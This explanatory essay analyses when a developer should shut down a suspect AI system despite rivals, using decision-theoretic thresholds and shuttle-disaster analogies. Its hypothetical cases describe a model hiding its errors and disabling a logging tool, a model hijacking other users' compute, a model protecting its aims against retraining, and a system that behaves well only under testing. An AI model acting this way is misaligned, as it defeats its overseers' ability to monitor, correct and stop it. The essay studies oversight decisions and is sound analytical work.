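# The strategic cost of shutting down a suspect AI system when a rival keeps running its own

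## What stopping an AI system involves and what a rival adds to the cost

An AI company can switch off one of its systems if it suspects the system is unsafe. Doing so costs money and upsets customers, and it can also give an advantage to a competitor that keeps a similar system running. That possible advantage gives developers and governments a reason to leave a suspect system on. The reason is strongest when the system is powerful, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

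Suppose a developer has the best model in the world, and its testers notice that the model hides some of its mistakes from the people who check its work. It has also twice disabled a logging tool that nobody asked it to touch. The cause might be a poorly designed training exercise, which engineers could perhaps fix in a week. Or the model might be pursuing a goal its developers never intended and hiding it from them. The testers cannot tell which explanation is right. Meanwhile, a competitor is about four months behind and shows no sign of slowing down.

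The model in this example is a *frontier system*, one of the most capable in existence when combined with the software around it. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend and would reject. The disabled logging tool is a *warning sign*, an observation that makes dangerous misalignment more likely without proving it. If the model is safe, the sign was a *false alarm*. The developer's four-month *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's current capability.

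### Degrees of loss of control

The worst fear is *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. Definitions vary widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared them and found that they differ even on whether people could ever regain control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where a system alters its safety constraints without authorization. By that definition, the model with the logging tool is arguably already out of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a much narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which a system must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

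Stix and colleagues deal with this by sorting cases into three degrees. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and used economic damage as a rough stand-in for both. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with economic damage below the level at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great expense. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

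A developer deciding whether to stop an AI system will usually have evidence of deviation and worry that the system is dangerously misaligned. Stopping at every deviation would mean stopping constantly, but by the time there is evidence of dangerous misalignment, a shutdown command may no longer work. The *evidence threshold* lies between these extremes. It is the probability of dangerous misalignment above which stopping is the better choice, and the presence of a rival tends to raise it.

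### The possible responses

A developer can do a lot to limit a suspect AI system without shutting it down completely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave an early account of the options, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. It covers models that customers reach through the developer's own servers. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public, nobody can enforce a recall. The paper's framework deals with outside access, but much of what a developer loses by shutting down a frontier system is its own use of that system.

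The least disruptive response is to restrict some uses of the model. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, banning high-stakes applications and limiting what the model may do unattended. Most of these measures address misuse by customers. When the model itself is suspect, the useful restrictions are those on its autonomy and its access to tools such as web browsing. The developer then loses long unattended jobs, which are much of the reason to use a capable model, but keeps nearly everything else.

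Withdrawing public access gives up the revenue and cuts off anyone who has built on the model. In two small precedents, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta removed its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many businesses do. The effect on the developer's lead is less obvious, because computing power that no longer serves the public can go to research instead. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, some executives argue against a public release for this reason. Their colleagues answer that without the revenue the company cannot keep building data centres.

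If the model writes the developer's code and runs its experiments, stopping its use inside the company slows all of the developer's work, including work on the next model and quite possibly the investigation of the fault.

Most developers that shut down a model would move their staff back to an older one and lose whatever only the newer one could do. But the older model may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which "Model D" hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. Its developer shuts it down and cancels planned training runs. The developer also refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could behave the same way, so for a while it has no model to offer.

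Retraining takes computing power and, worse, an unknown amount of time. Sometimes further training of the existing model is enough. But testers may be unable to tell whether a model has dropped a bad habit or learned to hide it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one company deploys its retrained model without being able to rule out that the model is only hiding the habit. Later in the scenario, an official evaluation concludes that a misaligned model of this kind could probably protect its aims against further training. Its developer would then have to train a new model by different methods.

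A *development pause* is among the options that give up the most. It halts the training of more capable systems, whether or not existing ones keep running, and so gives up whatever the next models would have brought. It makes sense if the fault seems to lie in the methods and not just in one model. A *shutdown* is narrower and takes a suspect system out of use, temporarily or permanently, including to retrain or replace it. A company can shut down one model and go on training the next, or pause training and leave a suspect model running. People easily confuse the two because much of the public argument in 2026 was about pauses. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in June that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, it meant AI development in general.

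Sometimes there is no time to try milder measures first. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have mechanisms that stop everything before anyone diagnoses the problem, and O'Brien and colleagues want something similar for AI. In the Model D story, an automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3% of responses are marked unsatisfactory. It is early morning and the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults a prepared plan and orders the full shutdown without asking anyone. Competitors play no part in the decision, but afterwards the developer presses them to keep models of comparable size off the internet until somebody has a test for the fault.

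### Ordinary costs and the strategic cost

Much of the harm from shutting down an AI system would occur even if its developer had no competitors. The developer loses income, pays refunds, damages its reputation and may face legal claims if its contracts promised uninterrupted service. Customers' applications break, and O'Brien and colleagues note that in some industries an outage could cause deaths. A developer can prepare for most of this by writing exceptions into its contracts, keeping a fallback ready and planning to contact safety-critical customers first.

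The *strategic cost* is the advantage over a rival that a developer loses by stopping, not the lost revenue or service. It depends on what the rival does, so no contract covers it. In the example, if the developer makes no progress for three months while the competitor keeps its pace, the developer's four-month lead shrinks to one month. If the stop lasts six months, the competitor ends up two months ahead.

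In practice the ordinary and strategic costs overlap, because customers who leave may take their money to the competitor, which can spend it on computing power. O'Brien and colleagues in 2023 listed this problem among the reasons a company might set its threshold for action too high: the careful firm pays for the stop and a less careful one benefits, at least until it has a serious accident of its own. They also feared that openly available models would soon match the withdrawn one, in which case the stop would add little safety for its cost.

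### When the rival is another state

If two competing companies are in the same country, stopping one company's AI system mostly shifts business to the other. The government loses little if the leader and the runner-up change places, unless the new leader is more careless. It has more to lose when the competitor is in a rival state. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months and added that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks was attacking a proposed approval agency for AI, not discussing a suspect model, but time lost to a shutdown would also cut into that lead.

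A company's decision to shut down its model matters nationally when people use the model for defence, cyber security or AI research. Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial providers for computing and models, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that it is not always clear who would get scarce capacity in a crisis. A developer's shutdown could affect a military headquarters that had no say in it. In cyber security, a model that finds flaws in software lets defenders patch them before attackers exploit them. If defenders lose their model while attackers keep theirs, only the attackers keep finding new flaws. In AI research, the effect of lost time may compound, since a model that speeds up research helps to build its own successor. A rival that keeps such a model running for three months could gain more than three months on the company that stopped.

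A country would lose the most by stopping AI systems used for military purposes or AI research. Stix and colleagues list both, along with critical infrastructure, as examples of high-stakes settings for loss of control, so a misaligned system could also do the country the most damage there.

The Federation of American Scientists reasons that if leaders expect AI progress to be gradual and widely spread, they will see it as ordinary technology competition, with export controls and industrial policy. If they think a rival could gain a permanent lead, they may feel pressure to deploy faster and weaken safety constraints. In a military crisis, others may also read a delay as weakness, even when its purpose is to check the facts. This is an argument about incentives, not a record of what governments have done, but some politicians do talk this way. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives,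 said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would lose the edge to China, according to Reuters, as relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue instead that the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the President must decide whether to shut down the best American model after its tests come back ambiguous. Continuing might win the race with China, or it might lead to the AI winning instead of either country. The President orders the shutdown because the model is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and within weeks the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. The shutdown is only part of the reason, since Chinese hackers had stolen a copy of the same model shortly before.

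### The comparison with unilateral disarmament

Opponents of a one-sided stop sometimes call it unilateral disarmament. The phrase gets its force from the nuclear debates of the Cold War, especially in Britain, where the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted the country to give up its bomb without waiting for the Soviet Union. Aneurin Bevan, a leading figure on the Labour left, told the party in 1957 that this would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber." On this view, a country that disarms alone is exposed and has nothing left to bargain with.

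The comparison to disarmament fits a *unilateral pause*, which a developer or state begins without any agreement that rivals will pause too, better than it fits the shutdown of one suspect system. A developer that shuts down one system can go back to last year's model, and it can store the suspect model's weights and restart it later. The Chinese company in the AI Futures Project's scenario keeps that option when it freezes its stolen copies but saves the weights in case it changes its mind. That is closer to taking missiles off alert than to cutting them up. Only the most drastic measure on O'Brien and colleagues' list, destroying the model and everything associated with it, closely resembles scrapping a weapon.

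Because a stop is reversible, a developer can make it a *conditional pause*, which it continues only if rivals follow. That requires *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others have really stopped. Nuclear arms treaties offer a precedent. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown of AI development, it cited the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

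Comparing a shutdown to giving up a warhead also assumes that the thing given up would have protected its owner. That is a fair assumption about a warhead, which has no aims, but the developer of a suspect model doesn't know whether it holds. If the warning was a false alarm, the developer loses months of real advantage by stopping. If the warning was sound, the developer has given up something that was working against it, and a rival that continues with a similar model may be creating the same problem for itself.

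In one respect, though, the comparison may understate the disadvantage of stopping. A nuclear power with the smaller arsenal can still deter an attack as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike, so falling somewhat behind changes little. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this doesn't hold for artificial general intelligence, because whoever gets there first could keep the advantage almost indefinitely. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The argument rests on a guess, which nobody has been able to test, about how large and lasting the first mover's advantage would be. But even a much smaller advantage would mean that a stop isn't fully reversible. If the developer in the example clears its model after six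 months and switches it back on, it has the same model as before, and the competitor is still two months ahead.

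## How rivalry raises the evidence needed and lowers the value of a warning

A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has to decide how likely the danger must be before it shuts the model down. Doctors face much the same problem when they have to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. A rival makes a shutdown more like chemotherapy. The suspected danger is as bad as before, but shutting down a safe model does more harm when a rival keeps running its own, so the developer needs stronger evidence before it stops.

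### The evidence threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerously misaligned, *L* the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, *C* the ordinary cost of stopping it, and *S* the strategic cost.

If the developer keeps the system running, its expected loss is *pL*. If it stops, it pays *C* whatever the truth turns out to be. It pays *S* only if the system was safe, because a misaligned system wasn't a real advantage in the first place. The system is safe with probability 1 − *p*, so stopping is the better choice when

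*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*S*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the evidence threshold:

*p* > (*C* + *S*) / (*L* + *S*)

As long as the disaster would cost more than the ordinary stop, a larger *S* always raises this threshold.

The formula is a version of medical decision theory's threshold model, which doctors haven't widely used in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic form as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For a suspect AI system, *B* is *L* − *C*, the disaster avoided minus the ordinary cost of stopping, and *H* is *C* + *S*, everything the developer loses by stopping a safe system.

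Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only for illustration. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 100 units and an ordinary stop a loss of 2. Without a rival, the strategic cost *S* is zero and the threshold is 2%. If a rival raises *S* to 20 units, the threshold becomes 22/120, or 18.3%. The same system must now be about nine times as likely to cause the disaster before stopping it is worthwhile.

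Someone who opposes stopping might argue for counting *S* whether or not the model was safe, because the developer falls behind either way and a rival with a safe model would then be ahead for good. Counting *S* in both cases gives a threshold of 22%, so this choice makes little difference. The size of *S* matters far more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders as torn between falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press ahead. The article was about AI development in general, but the same fear of falling behind would lead a developer to assign a large *S* when deciding whether to stop one suspect model.

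### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 0.5% of systems like this one are dangerous, and the developer has a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 safe systems. Because most systems are safe, only 40 of the 538 alarms are correct, and a single alarm raises *p* from 0.5% to just 7.4%.

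One alarm raises the probability of danger to 7.4%, about fifteen times the developer's earlier estimate. That is above the 2% threshold at which a developer without a rival stops, but below the 18.3% threshold for a developer with one. On these numbers, the developer with a rival does better by continuing, even though it accepts the higher estimate.

Decision theorists measure the value of evidence by how much it lowers the expected loss, which it can do only by changing what somebody does. Without a test, the developer would leave the system running at an expected loss of 0.5 units. If it has no rival, the test lowers the expected loss from disaster by 0.40 units but adds 0.11 units of expected loss from stops, mostly needless ones, so the test is worth 0.29 units. If it has a rival and the strategic cost is 20 units, it leaves the system running whether or not the alarm sounds, so the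 test is worth nothing. The same is true at any strategic cost above about 5.9 units.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that the practical value of evaluations depends on whether their findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override accurate results. The calculation shows that this can happen even without bad faith or pressure from above.

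The warning has zero value only for the decision to stop. Engineers can still use it to decide where to look, and governments can use it to decide what to prepare for. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), an earlier formal model of the value of such tests, addresses this broader use. In that model, tests give a lower bound on what frontier systems can do, and the concern is that people who underestimate those capabilities will be unprepared.

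A perfect test would be worth 0.49 units with or without a rival, because a developer that relied on it would never stop a safe system and so would never incur the strategic cost. Rivalry lowers the value of tests that give false alarms. If the test in the example caught every dangerous system but still wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, an alarm would raise *p* only to 9.1%, and a developer with a rival would keep its system running. If the test caught 80% of dangerous systems, as in the example, but wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of safe ones, one alarm would be enough to justify stopping. So a developer in a race should probably put more effort into reducing false alarms than into catching the last few dangerous systems.

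### Why a second alarm often adds little

Suppose the developer runs a second test that is just as accurate as the first and independent of it. The second test flags 32 of the 40 dangerous systems that the first test flagged, and about 25 of the 498 safe systems that the first test flagged. Two alarms raise *p* to 56%, far above either threshold. The pair of tests is worth 0.26 units to the developer with a rival, nearly as much as the single test was worth to the developer without a rival.

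Following up a first alarm is more valuable when there is a rival. A developer without a rival has already stopped the system, so a second test can only show that the stop was unnecessary, which is worth 0.3 units. A developer with a rival is still running the system, and a second test is worth 4.8 units because it may prevent the disaster. On these numbers, having a rival is a good reason to investigate a warning sign quickly rather than drop it.

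But two warning signs about the same system are rarely independent. The model in the running example hid its mistakes and disabled a logging tool. A badly designed training exercise that rewarded clean-looking records could have produced both habits. In that case, the second sign adds very little evidence to the first.

Testing itself can be the shared cause of several warnings. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they are trying to please the researchers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give people what they seem to want, and safety researchers seem to want interesting results. In one experiment, the team told models that they were talking to real users, but the models still took between 15% and 55% of the conversations for tests. They did so more often when the text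 read like an AI researcher's. A safe but sycophantic model could therefore set off several tests for the same reason.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Baek and colleagues also looked inside one open model to see which motive explained its behavior, and they concluded that current methods can't distinguish sycophancy from *scheming*, the deliberate concealment of a model's own goals. They concede that a sophisticated schemer might choose to look misaligned even when it suspects a test. So testers can't dismiss an alarm by assuming the model was performing for the test, nor count five such alarms as five separate pieces of evidence.

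Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, and these checkers share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges to pick the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which means the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from different companies were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar result by Kohli, who found that the votes of nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

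*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do models that are individually accurate. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference to their independence. Adding weaker open models to six frontier judges helped more, roughly doubling the independent evidence from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. Despite this added independence, the mixed panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the best three frontier judges.

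These judges were comparing answers, not looking for misalignment, so their error rates don't carry over directly, but they give a sense of how much correlation matters. If the errors of the two tests in the example had a correlation of 0.21, two alarms would raise *p* to 21%, just above the threshold for shutting down when there is a rival. With a correlation of 0.56, two alarms would raise it to only 11%, and the developer would keep the system running.

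Counting signs has the same weakness. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 based on seven indicators, including scheming, deception and self-preserving behaviour. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and three for Level 4. But the indicators overlap. A model that conceals its errors shows self-preserving behaviour by the paper's definition and could easily count as deceptive as well, so one fault could push a system up two levels.

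Several tests that raise no alarm may also be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses a misaligned system that can sometimes tell a test from real use. Such a system may have a good chance of reaching deployment and misbehaving there, and extra tests may not improve the chance of catching it. If the system can rely on eventually seeing something that no test would contain, it only has to behave well until then.

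### Stopping part of the way

The calculation changes if the developer can restrict the model instead of shutting it down. Suppose it suspends the model's long unattended jobs and cuts off its access to outside tools, and that this removes half the danger. The restriction has an ordinary cost of 1 unit and a strategic cost of 2. Restricting the model is better than carrying on when 50*p* > 1 + 2(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of 5.8%. A single alarm, which raises *p* to 7.4%, is again enough to justify acting.

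The restriction raises the test's value to only about 0.05 units, a sixth of its value without a rival, because half the danger remains and most alarms are still false. It also makes a full shutdown harder to justify. A shutdown now has to be better than the restriction, not just better than doing nothing, so its threshold rises from 18.3% to 28%. But the restriction makes waiting for a second test safer. All of this assumes that the restriction removes half the danger, which is doubtful if the model can find ways around it.

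OpenAI's monitoring uses brief stops of this kind. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A short pause sets OpenAI back very little against its rivals, so it can tolerate many pauses over false alarms. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would be hard to sustain if every pause set the company back by months.

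Graded responses work better if the developer decides in advance what triggers each one. Otherwise it has to estimate *p* and *S* during an incident, when the rival's progress is easy to see and the disaster is still hypothetical. Some published policies don't specify these triggers clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% on this point. The company had promised to pause development "when necessary" and to take a model off the market as a last resort, but hadn't said precisely what would make it do either.

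### When the rival's system could cause the disaster

So far the rival has only been a competitor that gains ground. But it may be running a system with the same fault, and a disaster caused by that system could harm the developer just as badly. Let *d* be the change in the probability of such a disaster if the developer stops. Stopping then has an additional expected cost of *dL*, and the threshold becomes

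(*C* + *S* + *dL*) / (*L* + *S*)

If *d* is positive, the stop makes the rival more dangerous. For example, customers and investors might move to a more careless company, which could then build faster. A *d* of +0.05 raises the threshold to 22.5%. If *d* is negative, the stop makes the rival safer, perhaps because the rival checks its own system for the fault or pauses as well. A *d* of −0.10 lowers the threshold to 10%, which is still too high for a single alarm to change the decision. That would take a *d* of about −0.13.

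Small changes in the rival's behaviour therefore matter a great deal. In the example, cutting the risk from the rival's system by ten percentage points cancels half of the strategic cost. The formula takes *d* as given, whereas game-theoretic models of two racing states try to derive the rival's reaction. The formula also adds the harm from the two disasters as if both could happen in full, which overstates the total if either one would kill everyone.

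### How rivalry might weaken warnings indirectly

Rivalry could also affect how many warnings a developer gets and how its staff react to them. Developers may test less, because a company that expects to keep its model running anyway has little reason to pay for a test, especially one that might leave an embarrassing record. This follows from the theoretical model, but it is conjecture about real AI companies. In 2024, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* described investment in testing as very low compared with the money going into more capable systems, but low investment could have many causes. The theoretical model also gives a reason to test more, since a rival makes a good follow-up test worth much more. Companies in a race may spend less on cheap, noisy tests and more on good ones.

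A second possibility is that managers ask for proof that can't arrive in time. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example outside AI, the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch in January 1986, a subcontractor's engineers warned that the rubber seals in the booster rockets might not work at the forecast temperature of about −1°C. Managers told them to provide evidence. Nobody had tested the seals enough below 12°C to provide it, and the managers didn't accept the lack of data as a reason to wait. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

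NASA was under pressure from costs and earlier delays, not from a rival about to launch, so Challenger shows only that pressure of some kind can have this effect. The problem may be worse with AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the most serious levels, the time between detecting a problem and having to act may be too short to contain it. A developer that waits for *p* to reach 18.3% may get no more evidence before the disaster happens. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the decision as one the developer makes only once.

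The two space shuttle disasters are further evidence that people get used to warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way a departure from the rules becomes acceptable when nothing bad follows. Engineers had found damage to the seals on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. One manager said afterwards that because they accepted and expected the damage, it was "no longer considered an anomaly". Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a study showing that the number of anomalies reported across the shuttle programme fell over time before each disaster. This was probably because staff had stopped reporting familiar faults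 rather than because engineers had fixed them.

A rival could easily encourage this. In the example, the developer without a rival stops after every alarm, while the one with a rival never stops, so its staff see hundreds of alarms and nothing happens. Sedlar and colleagues describe a similar drift in high-risk industries, where organisations start out anxious to avoid accidents but, after a quiet period, start cutting precautions that seem unnecessary. Once a problem is routine, people may not know whether they should still mention it. In interviews for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, hospital staff were unsure about raising problems that everyone around them treated as normal. One clinician was surprised on arrival by how loose the rules for requesting blood were, but later came to accept them.

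Research on near misses supports part of this. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur.

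But false alarms don't always have this effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed the state and hit North Carolina. Fran approached later that year, and the researchers found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation.

The literature on normalised deviance has weaknesses. Most of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed are conceptual articles or case studies, and many of the cases start from an accident. Investigators don't study organisations that were right to get used to a harmless oddity. Some loss of alarm is also reasonable, because each alarm that comes to nothing is weak evidence that the test gives false alarms. But that record becomes a poor guide when conditions change. Before Challenger's cold-weather launch, damaged booster seals had held on warmer days. Similarly, a fault that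 did no harm in one AI model might do a lot in a more capable one.

For AI, there is mostly argument so far. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison endorses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take over the AI system that reads it. Willison worries that nobody will care about the weakness until it causes serious economic harm. That may well be right, but the essay is a warning by analogy and doesn't measure how AI companies behave.

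### Limits of the calculation

The result is sensitive to inputs that people disagree about. The results below are for the example with a rival after a single alarm, with one number changed at a time.

| Change to the example | *p* after one alarm | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 18.3% | Continue |
| 2% of such systems are dangerous, not 0.5% | 24.6% | 18.3% | Stop |
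| The test misfires on 1% of safe systems, not 5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | Stop |
| The disaster costs 1,000 units, not 100 | 7.4% | 2.2% | Stop |
| The strategic cost is 5 units, not 20 | 7.4% | 6.7% | Stop |
| The strategic cost is 100 units, not 20 | 7.4% | 51% | Continue |

Two careful people could easily disagree about whether 0.5% or 2% of such systems are dangerous, since there is no long record of similar systems. The losses are even harder to agree on. Someone who thinks a misaligned system could kill everyone, and that a rival's lead would last a few years, will put *L* at hundreds of times *S*, while someone who thinks a hostile state would use its lead to dominate the world permanently may see little difference between *L* and *S*. The formula doesn't include a scale for comparing these outcomes, and there is no agreed one.

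Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That is a reasonable threshold for paying attention, but whether it justifies shutting a system down depends on the size of the disaster. If the strategic cost of a shutdown is 20 units, a 5% probability is too low to justify it for a disaster of 100 units and more than high enough for one of 1,000.

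The definition of *p* also needs care. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against defining a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the calculation then counts the same risk twice. The same mistake is easy to make with "dangerous misalignment", which could mean that a system has bad aims or that it will cause a disaster. Suppose *p* is the probability of bad aims and only one in four such systems would cause the disaster. The expected loss from a bad system is then 25 units instead of 100, and the threshold with a rival is 49%. If the testers had already included that one-in-four chance in their estimate of *p*, reducing *L* as well would make the system look much safer than it is.

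Finally, real decision makers don't simply minimise expected losses. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ greatly from the calculated ones, and that people often violate the theory behind the model. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* adds gut reactions to the calculation and finds that a doctor who fears a treatment's harms enough will demand more certainty before giving it. An executive may react the same way to a shutdown, because everyone would see the harm done by a needless one and might blame whoever ordered it. If the executive gives that harm double weight, the threshold in the example rises from 18.3% to 31%. An executive who refuses to risk human survival for any gain might have a threshold well under 2%, whether or not there is a rival.

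## The case for keeping the system running

Some people who think AI could kill everyone still want the more careful developers to keep going. They argue that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the danger in place and gives up its influence over it. They also argue that a lead over rivals provides a limited amount of time, which a developer should save for the most dangerous stage. Both arguments are mostly about development pauses, so they don't always apply to shutting down one suspect model.

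### When only the careful developer stops

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

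Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. If many organisations can build powerful AI and one careful company leaves, those that remain are less careful on average. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so the company's departure would remove some of those defences.

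A company that stops may also lose its influence on other companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works, to a lesser degree, for one that isn't in the lead. A shutdown that set Anthropic back a few months would therefore reduce its influence without ending it. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and his company would lose a great deal in a pause.

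None of this is an argument for leaving a suspect model running. Amodei counts holding a model back among the things that make AI safer, and he wants the whole field to slow down, to the point of delaying Anthropic's own next training run by at least six weeks. The developer in the running example could agree with everything he says and still shut down its model while training the next one. But if his reasons are sound, the developer would give up more by shutting the model down than it might have thought.

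The strength of this case depends partly on *d*, the change in the probability that a rival's system causes a disaster if the developer stops. If careful developers restrain the others, *d* is positive. But with the numbers used earlier, *d* would have to reach 0.38 before the developer should keep running a model that has a 50% chance of being dangerous. This means that one company's shutdown would have to make a disaster at its rival 38 percentage points more likely, which is hard to believe of a temporary shutdown and not much easier to believe of a permanent one.

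Fear of authoritarian states can raise the evidence threshold much further. Someone who thinks a hostile state's victory would be as bad as the disaster will put the strategic cost at 100 units, which makes the threshold 51% even if *d* is zero. If *d* is 0.10, the threshold is 56%. This person could reasonably leave a model on after a serious warning, but would still shut it down once it was clearly more likely than not to be dangerous.

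This case assumes that the rival won't stop either, and there is an economic reason to expect it to continue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which having AI do a task keeps getting cheaper, while checking the result stays expensive because it takes human time. As a result, companies can afford to use AI for more and more kinds of work that they can't afford to check. A company then profits by using unchecked systems, since it keeps the gains while the rest of society bears much of the risk. A competitor that waits for the checks earns less and may not survive.

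The same model gives a reason to doubt that the reckless company gains as much as it appears to. Unchecked AI agents can produce work that scores well on whatever the company measures but isn't what anyone wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility" and describe it as a hidden debt that builds up while the figures look good. If a rival runs an unchecked system for three months, some of its progress may be counterfeit utility. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for better means of checking and to make companies liable for the rare but severe harms their systems cause, and they don't conclude that careful companies should check less.

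### Security as a matter of who is ahead

People who see AI mainly as a matter of national security often care more about how their country's systems compare with a rival's than about how capable those systems are. In a simple model, two states each advance by one step a month, and each state's security depends only on how many steps it is ahead or behind. If one state stops for three months and the other doesn't, the first loses three steps relative to the other. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but either state could have gained three steps by carrying on. In this model, carrying on therefore leaves a state three steps better off whatever its rival does, and stopping alone always makes it less secure.

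This conclusion follows because the model leaves out any danger from the system itself. Suppose each step of advantage is worth *v*, and each month of running the system brings an expected loss of *h* because the system might be misaligned. Running it for another month is then better only if *v* is greater than *h*. If *h* is greater, a state should stop even if its rival never does.

When *v* is greater than *h*, both states carry on, neither gets ahead, and each bears *h* every month for no gain. Both would be better off stopping together, but neither gains by stopping first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it describes the view of people who oppose a lone stop but would welcome a joint one. When David Sacks said that every month counts in the contest with China, he was in effect claiming that *v* is large. A warning sign is evidence that *h* is large too, so *v* and *h* have to be weighed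 against each other.

### Whether anyone can know that a rival has stopped

States could escape the dilemma by agreeing to stop together, if each could tell in time whether the other was cheating. Some opponents of a pause argue that nobody will ever be able to tell, and that continuing is therefore the only rational choice.

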